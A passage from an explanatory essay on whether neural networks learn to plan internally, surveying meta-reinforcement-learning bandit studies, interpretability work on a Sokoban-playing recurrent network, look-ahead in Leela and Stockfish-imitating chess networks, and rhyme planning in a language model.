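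In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind trained such networks by a model-free method. Duan and colleagues used the same approach that year and called it RL² because it uses one reinforcement learning algorithm to learn another, as *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

The first test was a *two-armed bandit*, a choice between two slot machines that pay out with different unknown probabilities. Wang and colleagues drew new probabilities for every episode and let the network make 100 choices. After 20,000 training episodes, they froze the network's parameters and tested it on 300 new episodes, measuring the reward it lost by not always choosing the better machine. The network lost less than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than Gittins indices, a method that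 is optimal for this problem. They chose the best five of 100 training settings using half of the test episodes, and these results are from the other half. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, it did no better than chance, so it must have been learning from the rewards it received.

The network also learned what its tasks had in common. In some versions, the two machines' probabilities always added up to 1, so a failure on one machine was evidence in favour of the other. Networks trained on these versions did better on them than a network trained on unrelated machines, but did worse than that network when the machines were unrelated.

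In another experiment, the network had only five choices per episode among eleven machines. One machine paid 5, nine paid 1, and the eleventh paid at most 1, but its exact payment showed which machine paid 5. The network learned to try the eleventh machine first and then use the best one for the rest of the episode. Because the informative machine was the same one in every episode, training could have taught the network a fixed routine of trying that machine first and then using the one its payment identified. Giving up an immediate reward to learn something useful looks like planning, but with this routine the network would not have to predict the value of the information.

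Training also did not always produce a good learner. In a visual task based on an experiment with monkeys, the network saw two unfamiliar images and had to discover which one brought a reward. The best networks chose correctly from the second trial onwards. But even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs with one type of network reached this level, and only 26% with a simpler type. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) reports that such networks performed almost as well as asymptotically optimal algorithms on simple tasks, but that complex tasks remained a problem for future research.

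### The designers' choice of tasks

Wang and colleagues chose families of tasks in which learning improves performance, and gave the network the reward information it needed to learn. Their results therefore cannot show that an outer optimizer will produce learners under ordinary conditions, and the same method can also produce networks that do not learn.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, used a bandit with one machine that always pays 0. The other pays an average of μ, which they drew for each episode from a normal distribution with a mean of −1. The second machine is usually a bad choice, but it is sometimes better than the first, and the only way to find out is to try it. If the agent can make T choices in its lifetime, the best number of trials to spend finding out is

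n* = argmax over n of [−n + E((T − n) × μ × P(μ̂ > 0))]

The first term is the average cost of n trials. The second is the expected gain from using the machine for the remaining T − n choices if its estimated value, μ̂, is above 0.

The best n is zero when μ varies so little that the second machine is almost never worth using, or when individual payments are so erratic that the agent could not estimate μ in time to benefit. Lange and Sprekeler trained 400 networks across a range of conditions, and the networks' behaviour matched these predictions. Some explored and then chose the better machine, while others always chose the machine that paid 0, even in episodes where the other was better. Networks learned in a wider range of conditions when the lifetime was longer.

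They then trained 1,000 networks under conditions where learning was only slightly better than not learning. Some learned to explore, while others never tried the second machine. Both strategies were local optima, so a network that had settled into not learning could not improve by a small change. Hubinger and colleagues raised the same reachability problem for planning, a much more complex ability.

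Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, tested the effect of a changing target more directly. They studied *in-context learning*, in which a transformer adapts to examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. They compared this to the water flea *Daphnia* growing a protective helmet only if it detects chemicals from predators. A transformer can instead store the answer in its parameters, as a genome stores an inherited trait.

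In one of their tasks, Ku and colleagues gave each of 1,623 handwritten characters a label of 0 or 1. The network saw two labelled characters, one of which matched the character it had to label, so it could either copy the label or recall it from training. They varied how often the correct labels changed during training and how often the labels in the input were right, then tested the networks on inputs that contradicted the training labels. Networks copied from the input when the correct labels had changed often and the input had been reliable. They recalled labels from training when the correct labels had been stable, unless the input had always been right, in which case they still copied.

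When the labels never changed, networks often copied them from the input early in training and gradually switched to using stored labels. Ku and colleagues compare this to *genetic assimilation*, the process by which a response to the environment becomes inherited. The biologist Conrad Waddington produced it in fruit flies. He exposed pupae to heat, which altered the wings of some flies, and bred only from those flies. Eventually, flies developed the altered wings without the heat.

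The order depends on which strategy is easier to acquire. Copying a label is easier than memorizing 1,623 labels, so copying came first. When Ku and colleagues reduced the number of characters to 100, the networks memorized first and turned to the input later. When the task was to predict points on a curve, networks also started with a stored approximation and learned to use the examples later.

These experiments support part of Hubinger and colleagues' argument, that varied tasks make it worthwhile to leave work to run time, although copying a label from the input is much simpler than planning. The experiments also add two conditions that the toy model leaves out: the system must receive reliable information about its present situation, and it must have enough time left to use what it learns.

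### Whether these networks plan

Wang and colleagues describe what their networks learned as a full reinforcement learning algorithm. For the simple bandit, however, a network can do well by keeping track of a few statistics. If a machine's probability of paying is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, then after w wins and l losses the best estimate of it is

(w + 1)/(w + l + 2)

Three wins and one loss, for example, give an estimate of 4/6, or 67%. The best next choice depends only on the wins and losses on both machines and the number of choices left. Training could teach the network to update these numbers and map each combination of them to an action. Lange and Sprekeler call what such networks do "amortized Bayesian inference". The network would still learn about each new pair of machines, but it would not search among options at run time, so it would not be a mesa-optimizer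 by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

Wang and colleagues also gave a network a version of the two-step task that Daw and colleagues had used with people. The network's choices matched the model-based pattern almost perfectly, although it had been trained with a model-free method.

But this version of the task had only two possible situations. One second-stage state paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and all that changed between episodes was which state paid out more. The network could have imitated planning by using Akam and colleagues' latent-state strategy, with a stored first choice for each situation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their result has other interpretations. The network had also played a great many episodes, so there was ample opportunity for training to produce such a shortcut.

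In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, works like one of these networks. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), the proposal accounts for the model-based pattern in the two-step task and for the way animals learn faster after practice on similar problems. Hattori and colleagues later found supporting evidence in part of this region. Animals' improvement between sessions depended on changes in the connections between neurons, while learning within a session depended on the neurons' ongoing activity. If the proposal is right, one lifetime contains both an outer and an inner loop, and natural selection need not have built the inner one directly.

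Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a small transformer on mazes and examined its internal computations as well as its choices. The transformer received a record of another agent's wandering through a new maze, followed by a location, and had to give the best next move. On a five-by-five grid, it usually took an efficient route to the reward when the record showed the reward being found only once. It also took shortcuts in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices, and these shortcuts often went through places missing from the record.

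Fang and Rajan looked for the intermediate steps that a route planner would need. When the network chose a move, it drew mainly on memories of places near its location and places near the reward. It still chose correctly when they blocked its access to memories of the places in between. On the grid, the network seemed to arrange the remembered places on an internal map, calculate the direction of the reward, and move that way.

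The network solved branching mazes differently. In a maze of 127 places, the best move from all but six is back towards the entrance. Those six lie on the path from the entrance to the reward. While reading the record, the network appears to have linked remembered moves backwards from the reward and marked the places on this path. When it had to move, it checked whether its location was marked and, if not, went back towards the entrance.

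Fang and Rajan conclude that the network used neither stored values nor planning in the usual sense. Their strongest evidence is against planning at the moment of choice. At run time, the network linked moves backwards from a reward, which is part of working out a route, but it did so before it knew where it would have to start. Economides and colleagues suggested that practised human players of the two-step task may also plan before they have to choose. Still, Fang and Rajan found no sign that the network predicted the results of several moves and chose between them. They accept that other training might produce more conventional planning. They trained their network on the correct moves, whereas Wang and colleagues trained theirs on reward.

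Designers can also add the planning themselves. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, started from transformers that learn in context by imitating existing reinforcement learning algorithms. Such transformers also imitate the algorithms' slow improvement. Son and colleagues also trained their transformer to predict the results of actions, and had it simulate possible outcomes before acting. It performed better than earlier methods and needed much less experience in each new task. This suggests that planning can help a system that already learns in context.

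## Sokoban: a network that learned to plan without being built to

None of the simulated outer loops described so far clearly produced a planner. The best-studied example of a planner produced this way is a neural network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Its designers trained it by model-free reinforcement learning and gave it neither a search procedure nor a model of the game. Other researchers later found plans inside the network and changed its moves by changing those plans.

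### The puzzle and the network

These experiments use a version of Sokoban in which the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box in the wrong corridor can cut off the rest of the board. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target may earn a quick reward but make the level impossible to finish. A player who can foresee this has an advantage over one who discovers the mistake many moves later.

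Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the network, which they called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Most later work examines a version with three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates these numbers by applying the same small filter at every square, so a square's new numbers depend mainly on its own old ones and those of its neighbours. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. It also keeps its stored numbers from one move to the next, so a computation can continue over many moves.

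Training rewarded the network for putting boxes on targets, gave it a larger reward for finishing a level, and penalized it slightly for every step. After a billion steps on 900,000 computer-generated levels, it solved 99% of new levels of the same kind, compared with 84% for a network with a built-in way to simulate future moves.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. In one test, they gave the network extra time to compute by holding the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised the success rate by about 5% on a harder set of levels, which a smaller network had failed ten times in a row. In 2019 this was some of the best evidence that the network planned. But a collection of heuristics that takes several rounds of computation to settle might also improve with extra time, so the test could not show what the network was computing.

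### Reading a plan from the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a DRC network they had trained. They required that a planner form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence what it does.

To look for plans they used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. If g is the list of 32 numbers that a layer stores for one square, the probe computes a score for each possible answer k,

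l_k = w_k · g

and gives the answer with the highest score. Here w_k is a list of 32 weights learned for that answer. A probe this simple can hardly solve a Sokoban level by itself, so if it predicts well, the network has probably done the work already.

For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each prediction was one of the four directions or "never". Because both predictions concerned the future, Bush and colleagues could check them only by letting the episode run to its end.

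Probes that read the network's activations did far better than probes that read the board directly. Probes barely improved when they were also given the activations of the surrounding squares, which indicates that the network stores each part of its plan at the matching place on its internal grid. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on the same type of network and tested them on hard levels. The F1 scores, which penalize both false alarms and missed cases, were 86.4% for box movements and 72.3% for the player's movements. The box probe correctly predicted about 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

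Bush and colleagues then decoded the plan tick by tick. Lines of predicted pushes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, and several routes grew at once. This resembles *bidirectional search*, a standard method that searches from the start and the goal at the same time. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans matched the player's eventual moves more and more closely.

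Some plans also changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating them. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor to a target. The box would have blocked the corridor, leaving the player unable to get behind it or to reach another box. Within a few ticks, the network had replaced this route with a longer one that worked. These are selected examples, mostly from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, so they show that such revisions happen but not how often.

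### Changing the plan

A probe may pick up information that has no effect on what a network does. To test whether the plans mattered, Bush and colleagues altered them. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and another 200 in which the player could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Left alone, the network took the short way. The researchers then added the probe's own weights to the activations at selected squares:

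g′ = g + w_k

They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the player then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size.

| Layer altered | Player takes the long path | Same, random weights | Box takes the long route | Same, random weights |
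|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route. In the examples they show, the plan decoded from the network then included the rest. This would be hard to explain if the probes had found only traces of a move the network had already chosen by other means.

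Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on ordinary hard levels, trying to change the direction of single moves. Altering the box plan produced the intended push in 49.3% of cases on average, and often failed when the push would have trapped a box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when a case counted as a success if the change worked for at least one of the three alternative directions. Altering the player's planned movements worked much less often, in 7.1% of cases on average and 20.7% on the more lenient count. This is probably because the network plans mainly in terms of boxes, and the player's own route matters only when the player is walking between pushes, as in Bush and colleagues' long-path levels.

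### When plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could decode its plans and how many more levels it solved when given five extra steps to compute. Both measures rose together, and the network reliably benefited from the extra steps only once its plans were fairly well formed, as one would expect if it used those steps to improve its plans.

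A later study found that part of the planning mechanism had formed after 19 million steps, less than 1% of a two-billion-step training run. This bears on Hubinger and colleagues' worry that much of a search algorithm might have to be in place before it improves performance at all. In Sokoban, the parts probably help early, because a mechanism that extends a route by one square is already useful when a box is next to its target, and each additional square lets it handle boxes farther away.

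### Walking in circles

Extra time helps the network mostly by keeping it from pushing boxes too soon. In levels that the network solved only when given six extra steps, Taufeeque and colleagues found that it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't get those extra steps.

The network also gains time on its own by sometimes walking the player in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces the reward. Most of these loops begin within the first five moves of a level. On hard levels, the decoded plan was worse at the start of a loop than at the same moment in other episodes, with an F1 score of 51% against 68%. It then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside loops. When the researchers made the player stand still for six steps at the beginning, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared. They also trained versions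 of the network with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, and waiting replaced many of the loops.

The loops resemble the pauses of rats at a junction when a choice is hard, but the network could loop without detecting that its plan is unfinished. A probe trained to detect whether the player was in a loop did poorly, with an F1 score of 31%. Training may simply have favoured harmless moves in positions where the plan was still weak, because the network then solved more levels.

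### How routes grow and compete

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the network's parameters. Each layer stores 32 numbers per square, one for each *channel*, which is a map of one feature over the whole board. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 carry parts of the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

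The plan develops roughly as follows:

1. Filters that respond to boxes and targets switch on the first squares of possible routes.
2. Other filters extend each route by a square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. They favour straight lines and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls produce negative values. If a route runs into a wall, these spread back along it and cancel its last steps, so that another branch can grow.
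4. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

The filters in the second step contain part of a model of the game, because they encode where a box ends up after a push. Nobody supplied this model or trained the network to predict anything about the board. The researchers also tested the third step by making the negative values at a wall positive, and the network stopped backtracking and drew a route through the wall.

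### Whether the network compares alternatives

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They looked for a separate value attached to each plan and found none. The network may only have extended and repaired a single plan.

The 2025 analysis makes that less likely. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and then one suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections through which the directions compete, both routes stayed active. So the network can represent alternative routes at once and has a mechanism for choosing between them.

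The network compares routes crudely, though. The researchers started it with two half-built routes for one box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. It apparently picks whichever route connects first and most strongly, regardless of length. This usually works because a route grows by a limited number of squares per tick, so short routes connect sooner.

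The network therefore predicts where pushes lead, drops routes that fail, and selects among the rest, so it is a simple runtime planner. Taufeeque and colleagues also call it a mesa-optimizer, treating the strength of a route as a learned measure of value. That label is more debatable, because Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and competition between routes to connect first may not count as one.

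### Unfamiliar levels

The ability carries over to some situations absent from training. Guez and colleagues trained the network on levels with four boxes and found that its success rate fell by only 3.5% with seven. Bush and colleagues made walls appear or vanish in the middle of a level, and in their examples the network changed its planned routes even though its parameters were frozen. A new wall changes what a push achieves, so this resembles Kenton and colleagues' proposed agent test, which frozen policies usually fail.

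Larger boards are harder. The network's final stage accepts only boards of the original size, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one that chose the same move about 78% of the time. They then tried levels from public collections:

| Size of level | Solved |
|---|---|
| No larger than in training | 221 of 486 |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 |

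Some of these failures may come from the substitute stage. But the network solved fewer than half of the levels even at the familiar size, and these levels are designed differently from the computer-generated ones. It solved simple zigzag corridors on boards of up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, however long it had to compute. According to the 2025 study, this happens because the signal that represents a route fades as the route gets longer. Multiplying the relevant parameters by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25, but larger increases could trap the plan in a loop. Gradient descent had made the signal only strong enough for the boards used in training. The network also made elementary mistakes, such as repeatedly trying to put two boxes on the same target in one level.

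### What the designers supplied

The DRC network's designers gave it an architecture that suits planning, though they did not build in a planner. Its internal grid matches the board, so a filter that extends a route by one square works anywhere on the board. Repeated ticks let the network reapply that filter. A recurrent network without the grid solved only 74% of levels and did not improve with extra time.

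Recurrence seems to matter less than the grid. A *ResNet*, a network that processes the board in a single pass, solved 96% of the ordinary levels in Guez and colleagues' comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict box movements from its activations with an F1 score of 84.5%, and its plan improved from layer to layer. This weakens the objection that gradient descent would be unlikely to produce the successive steps of a search in a network that cannot reuse its parameters. However, the ResNet computes a new plan for every move, so waiting before a move cannot improve the plan. It solved 59% of the harder levels, compared with 77% for the DRC network.

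The choice of training levels also mattered. Generated levels vary endlessly in layout but obey the same rules, which favours a planner. When Guez and colleagues cut the number of training levels from 900,000 to 1,000, the network did worse even on the levels it had trained on. They suggest that a large set includes enough easy levels to help the network learn to solve harder ones.

Planning emerged consistently under these conditions. The 2025 study found channels that store routes, and filters that extend them, in all five of the independently trained DRC networks it examined. This gives a rate at which planning emerged, which the human case cannot provide, but only for one architecture and one puzzle. Researchers also chose to study this network because it already behaved like a planner. Bush and colleagues also found preliminary signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but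 they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

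## Chess: strong play from a single pass through a network

The Sokoban network learned to plan from reward alone. A chess network can instead become strong by copying the answers of a program that searches. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a strong chess network would have to learn something like a tree search. Chess networks now play very well without an external search program, but it is harder to tell whether they have learned to search internally.

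### Copying a search engine

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to imitate Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches through future moves. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. For every legal move in every position, they gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single computer about 24 years.

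Their largest network had 270 million parameters in 16 layers. From a position x and a legal move y, it learned to predict Stockfish's estimate, Q_φ(x, y). To play, a simple program picks

y* = argmax over legal moves y of Q_φ(x, y)

The network therefore runs once for each legal move, or about 30 times per turn. Nothing outside it explores the opponent's replies.

Chess players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, in which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. In fast games on Lichess, the network reached 2895 against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, they suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that humans resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs may be better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes.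 Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the word "master" for such networks. They point out that online ratings are well above in-person ones, and that nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls.

The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a whole sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in its training data, so it can't have done this by remembering positions. Stockfish solved 99.8% with 50 milliseconds per legal move, the same time it had as the network's teacher. In a tournament between programs, Stockfish reached a rating of 2711 and the network 2299.

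The network sometimes had trouble finishing won games. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three moves looked no better than a mate in five. Unlike the Sokoban network, which carries its plan from one move to the next, the chess network keeps no record of its earlier moves, so it could wander between different ways of winning. When the network and Stockfish both gave all of the network's top five moves a chance of winning above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among them.

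### Where the searching happened

This is amortized optimization in the strict sense. Stockfish compared possible continuations in each training position, and gradient descent adjusted the network until it gave similar answers without repeating the comparison. The network also generalized from Stockfish's answers to new positions.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, also learns from search. As in AlphaGo, a *policy network* suggests moves to a tree search. The network then learns to match the share of the search spent on each move, so it is trained on the results of a search that used an earlier version of itself. The improved network guides later searches.

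Both networks learned by copying good moves that a search procedure had already found. This differs somewhat from the case Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, a network trained by reward, and from natural selection, which worked without such examples.

Miłosz and colleagues took a recent Leela network, which had learned from search, and trained it further without search, using reward from games against itself. About 2,000 training steps raised its success on mate-in-four puzzles from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength rose by at most 17 Elo points. In most of the puzzles it had previously failed, the network had ranked the winning move second. After the further training, it solved none of the puzzles in which it had originally given the solution a probability below about 5%. Reward improved the network's use of what it had learned from search, but this does not show what reward would produce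 in a network trained with it from the start.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

A network that copies a search might still learn to do some searching itself. Ruoss and colleagues found a hint of this by comparing small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Those with 8 to 32 layers solved about 80% of puzzles, while those with 2 and 4 layers solved 55% and 41%. Extra layers could provide the successive steps that a search needs, but they could also help a network recognize more complicated patterns.

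*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the internals of a policy network from the chess engine Leela, run without the engine's search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It stores a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can study what it represents about a particular square.

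Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network they studied solved but a weaker Leela network did not. These puzzles are more likely to require look-ahead, so the results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each side's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

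If the network takes the rook move into account when it chooses the knight move, it should store important information at h4. Jenner and colleagues tested this with *activation patching*. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the numbers it computed for one square at one layer with those from the changed position. If the correct move became much less likely, the network had been relying on information stored there.

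At layer 10, patching the square of the third move lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also found the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, leaving out the square of the first move and the one they had changed. Those effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

The network moves information between squares through components called *attention heads*. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first, which in the example means from h4 to g6. Cutting this connection lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

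Other heads follow how knights, bishops and rooks move. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the square where that piece would land on the third move. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, this lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5. The network therefore seems to use these heads to work out what the piece could do from its new square.

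A simple probe predicted where the third move would land from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters. Together with the patching results, this is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play.

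### How far the look-ahead reaches

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to later moves. The squares of the fifth and seventh moves also affected the choice of the first, but the information became harder to read the further ahead the move was, and the seventh move seemed close to the limit. The head in layer 12 also appeared to carry information back from these later moves.

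Cruz then studied 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. This suggests that its choice between first moves depends partly on what would happen later.

The effects depend a lot on the type of position. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved, as happens after many sacrifices. Such captures occurred in 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, compared with 47% before filtering. Cruz also found that some heads matter more when checkmate is near and others when it is not.

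Miłosz and colleagues measured how the newer Leela network's success rate falls as checkmates get longer. In a mate in five, the network has to choose all five of the winning side's moves correctly, so longer mates give it more chances to fail. Dividing the success rate at each length by the rate for mates one move shorter gives a rough estimate of how often the network gets the first move right, assuming the rest of the puzzle is about as hard as the shorter mate.

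| Length of mate | Whole solution correct | Estimated chance of a correct first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The first move appears to become harder to find as the mate gets longer. But the network still finds many mates in five, which last nine turns counting both sides, further than Cruz traced look-ahead in the older network. The newer network may look further ahead, or it may recognize a promising first move without representing the whole line.

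### Finding the right move and not playing it

Even when the look-ahead works, it does not always determine the network's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the Leela network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move if stopped at a middle layer, but it chose a different move at the final layer. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

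The network looked ahead in much the same way in both groups of puzzles. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers had learned a general preference for safety. They adjusted the activations at layer 13 to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. After this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. It failed some puzzles it had solved before, but solved more overall.

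The network also has a second output, which estimates who will win from a given position. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move higher than the one after the move the network chose. A program that tried both moves and compared the network's estimates for the resulting positions would usually have chosen the winning one.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the training method caused the network's mistakes by running Leela's training search on these puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search went to the winning move, so the network would have learned the right answer if the positions had been in its training data. The network's preference for safe moves probably came from ordinary positions, where that preference is sensible. The policy network had learned to imitate search, but it did not match the search's choices in these positions.

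### A shallow planner or stored patterns

One explanation of the look-ahead is that the network contains a shallow planner, which works out a few likely continuations, passes information about them back to the first move, and combines this with learned judgments about safety and position. Another is that the network has stored many tactical patterns. A pattern for a knight sacrifice followed by a rook checkmate might include the square where the rook will land. Disturbing that square would then stop the network from recognizing the pattern, even if it never worked out the sequence of moves.

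Cruz could not determine which explanation is correct. The same head carries information between many different pairs of squares and from several distances into the future, so it is probably not using a simple list of memorized combinations. But it might still be applying a general pattern, such as one for what follows a capture. Patching the squares of the opponent's moves also had little direct effect, although probes found some information about them. A planner would have to consider the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may not have mattered in their tests because it was usually obvious.

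More decisive experiments would change the predicted future instead of only disrupting it. In Sokoban, researchers wrote the beginning of a different route into the network, and it followed that route. In chess, they could try to change how the network represents the third move's result, from checkmate to a harmless check. If the network plans, it should then become less likely to choose the first move, in many kinds of positions. Researchers could also test whether the network represents the board as it would be after the opponent's reply, including which lines the moving pieces would open or block.

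Unfamiliar positions would help too, because a network that works out continuations from how the pieces move should rely less on having seen similar arrangements. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses such positions to test a network trained by Ruoss and colleagues' method. The tests include Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that Ruoss and colleagues' own network drops closer to amateur level in Chess960. This suggests that the network relies heavily on familiar arrangements, but playing strength alone can't show whether it failed to look ahead or misjudged the positions it foresaw. Puzzles with short forced mates in unfamiliar arrangements would better distinguish these two failures, because checkmate is always a win.

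For now, the evidence suggests that the network computes some future moves rather than relying on recall alone. Whether this counts as runtime planning depends mainly on whether the network compares several continuations. The best evidence so far that it does comes from Cruz's puzzles with two good first moves.

### What explicit search adds

These networks play much better with a search added. Ruoss and colleagues compared three ways of using the Leela and AlphaZero networks in the same tournament. The Leela network appears to be the one Jenner and colleagues studied.

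| How the program chooses | Leela's rating | AlphaZero's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The policy network's preferred move | 2292 | 1777 |
| The legal move with the best predicted result | 2418 | 1992 |
| Tree search with 400 simulations | 2858 | 2470 |

Search raised Leela's rating by 566 points over the policy network alone. That lead corresponds to an expected score of about 96% in games between the two. With search, Leela solved 99.6% of the puzzles, compared with 88.6% for the policy network alone.

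Networks without search have improved since then, but by much less. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a newer Leela network that reaches a rating of 2374 by playing its top-ranked move. They set their scale by giving Ruoss and colleagues' network its earlier rating of 2299, so the newer Leela network is roughly 80 points stronger than the older one when both play without search.

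Monroe and colleagues also used their network in the full Leela engine. It made the engine over 100 points stronger than an earlier network did. Versions of this engine, which still used search, beat Stockfish in the final of one major computer tournament and won two others. The network also depended on search for its training, since it learned from games in which an earlier version of Leela examined 600 positions before each move.

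## Language models: planning ahead within the network and in written reasoning

Developers train chess networks to choose good moves, but they first train a language model only to continue text. This stage, called *pretraining*, adjusts the network's parameters so that it predicts each *token* (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The model writes one token per forward pass and adds it to the input for the next pass. It can write a rhyming couplet or a proof that reaches its conclusion, even though nobody tells it to plan.

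A language model could plan in its activations, by representing a later word while it chooses the current one. It could also plan in text, by writing down options and working through them before it answers. Alternatively, engineers could build a program around the model that keeps notes, calls tools and prompts the model to draw up and revise a plan. Such a program is weak evidence about what gradient descent produces, because engineers designed the planning procedure, as they did with AlphaGo's search. The first two kinds of planning are better evidence, because training can produce them without anyone specifying how the planning should work.

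### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The second line of a couplet has to end in a word that rhymes and makes sense. A writer can improvise and hope to find a suitable word at the end, or pick the last word first and write towards it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for this difference inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They trained a second network to break the model's activations down into *features*, components that each respond to something recognizable, such as a word or a sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline, the token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second line.

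The researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit", and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. When they repeated the change at different tokens of the carrot poem, it worked only at the newline. This suggests that the model chose its rhyme before writing the line, since otherwise a change at the end of the line should have worked too.

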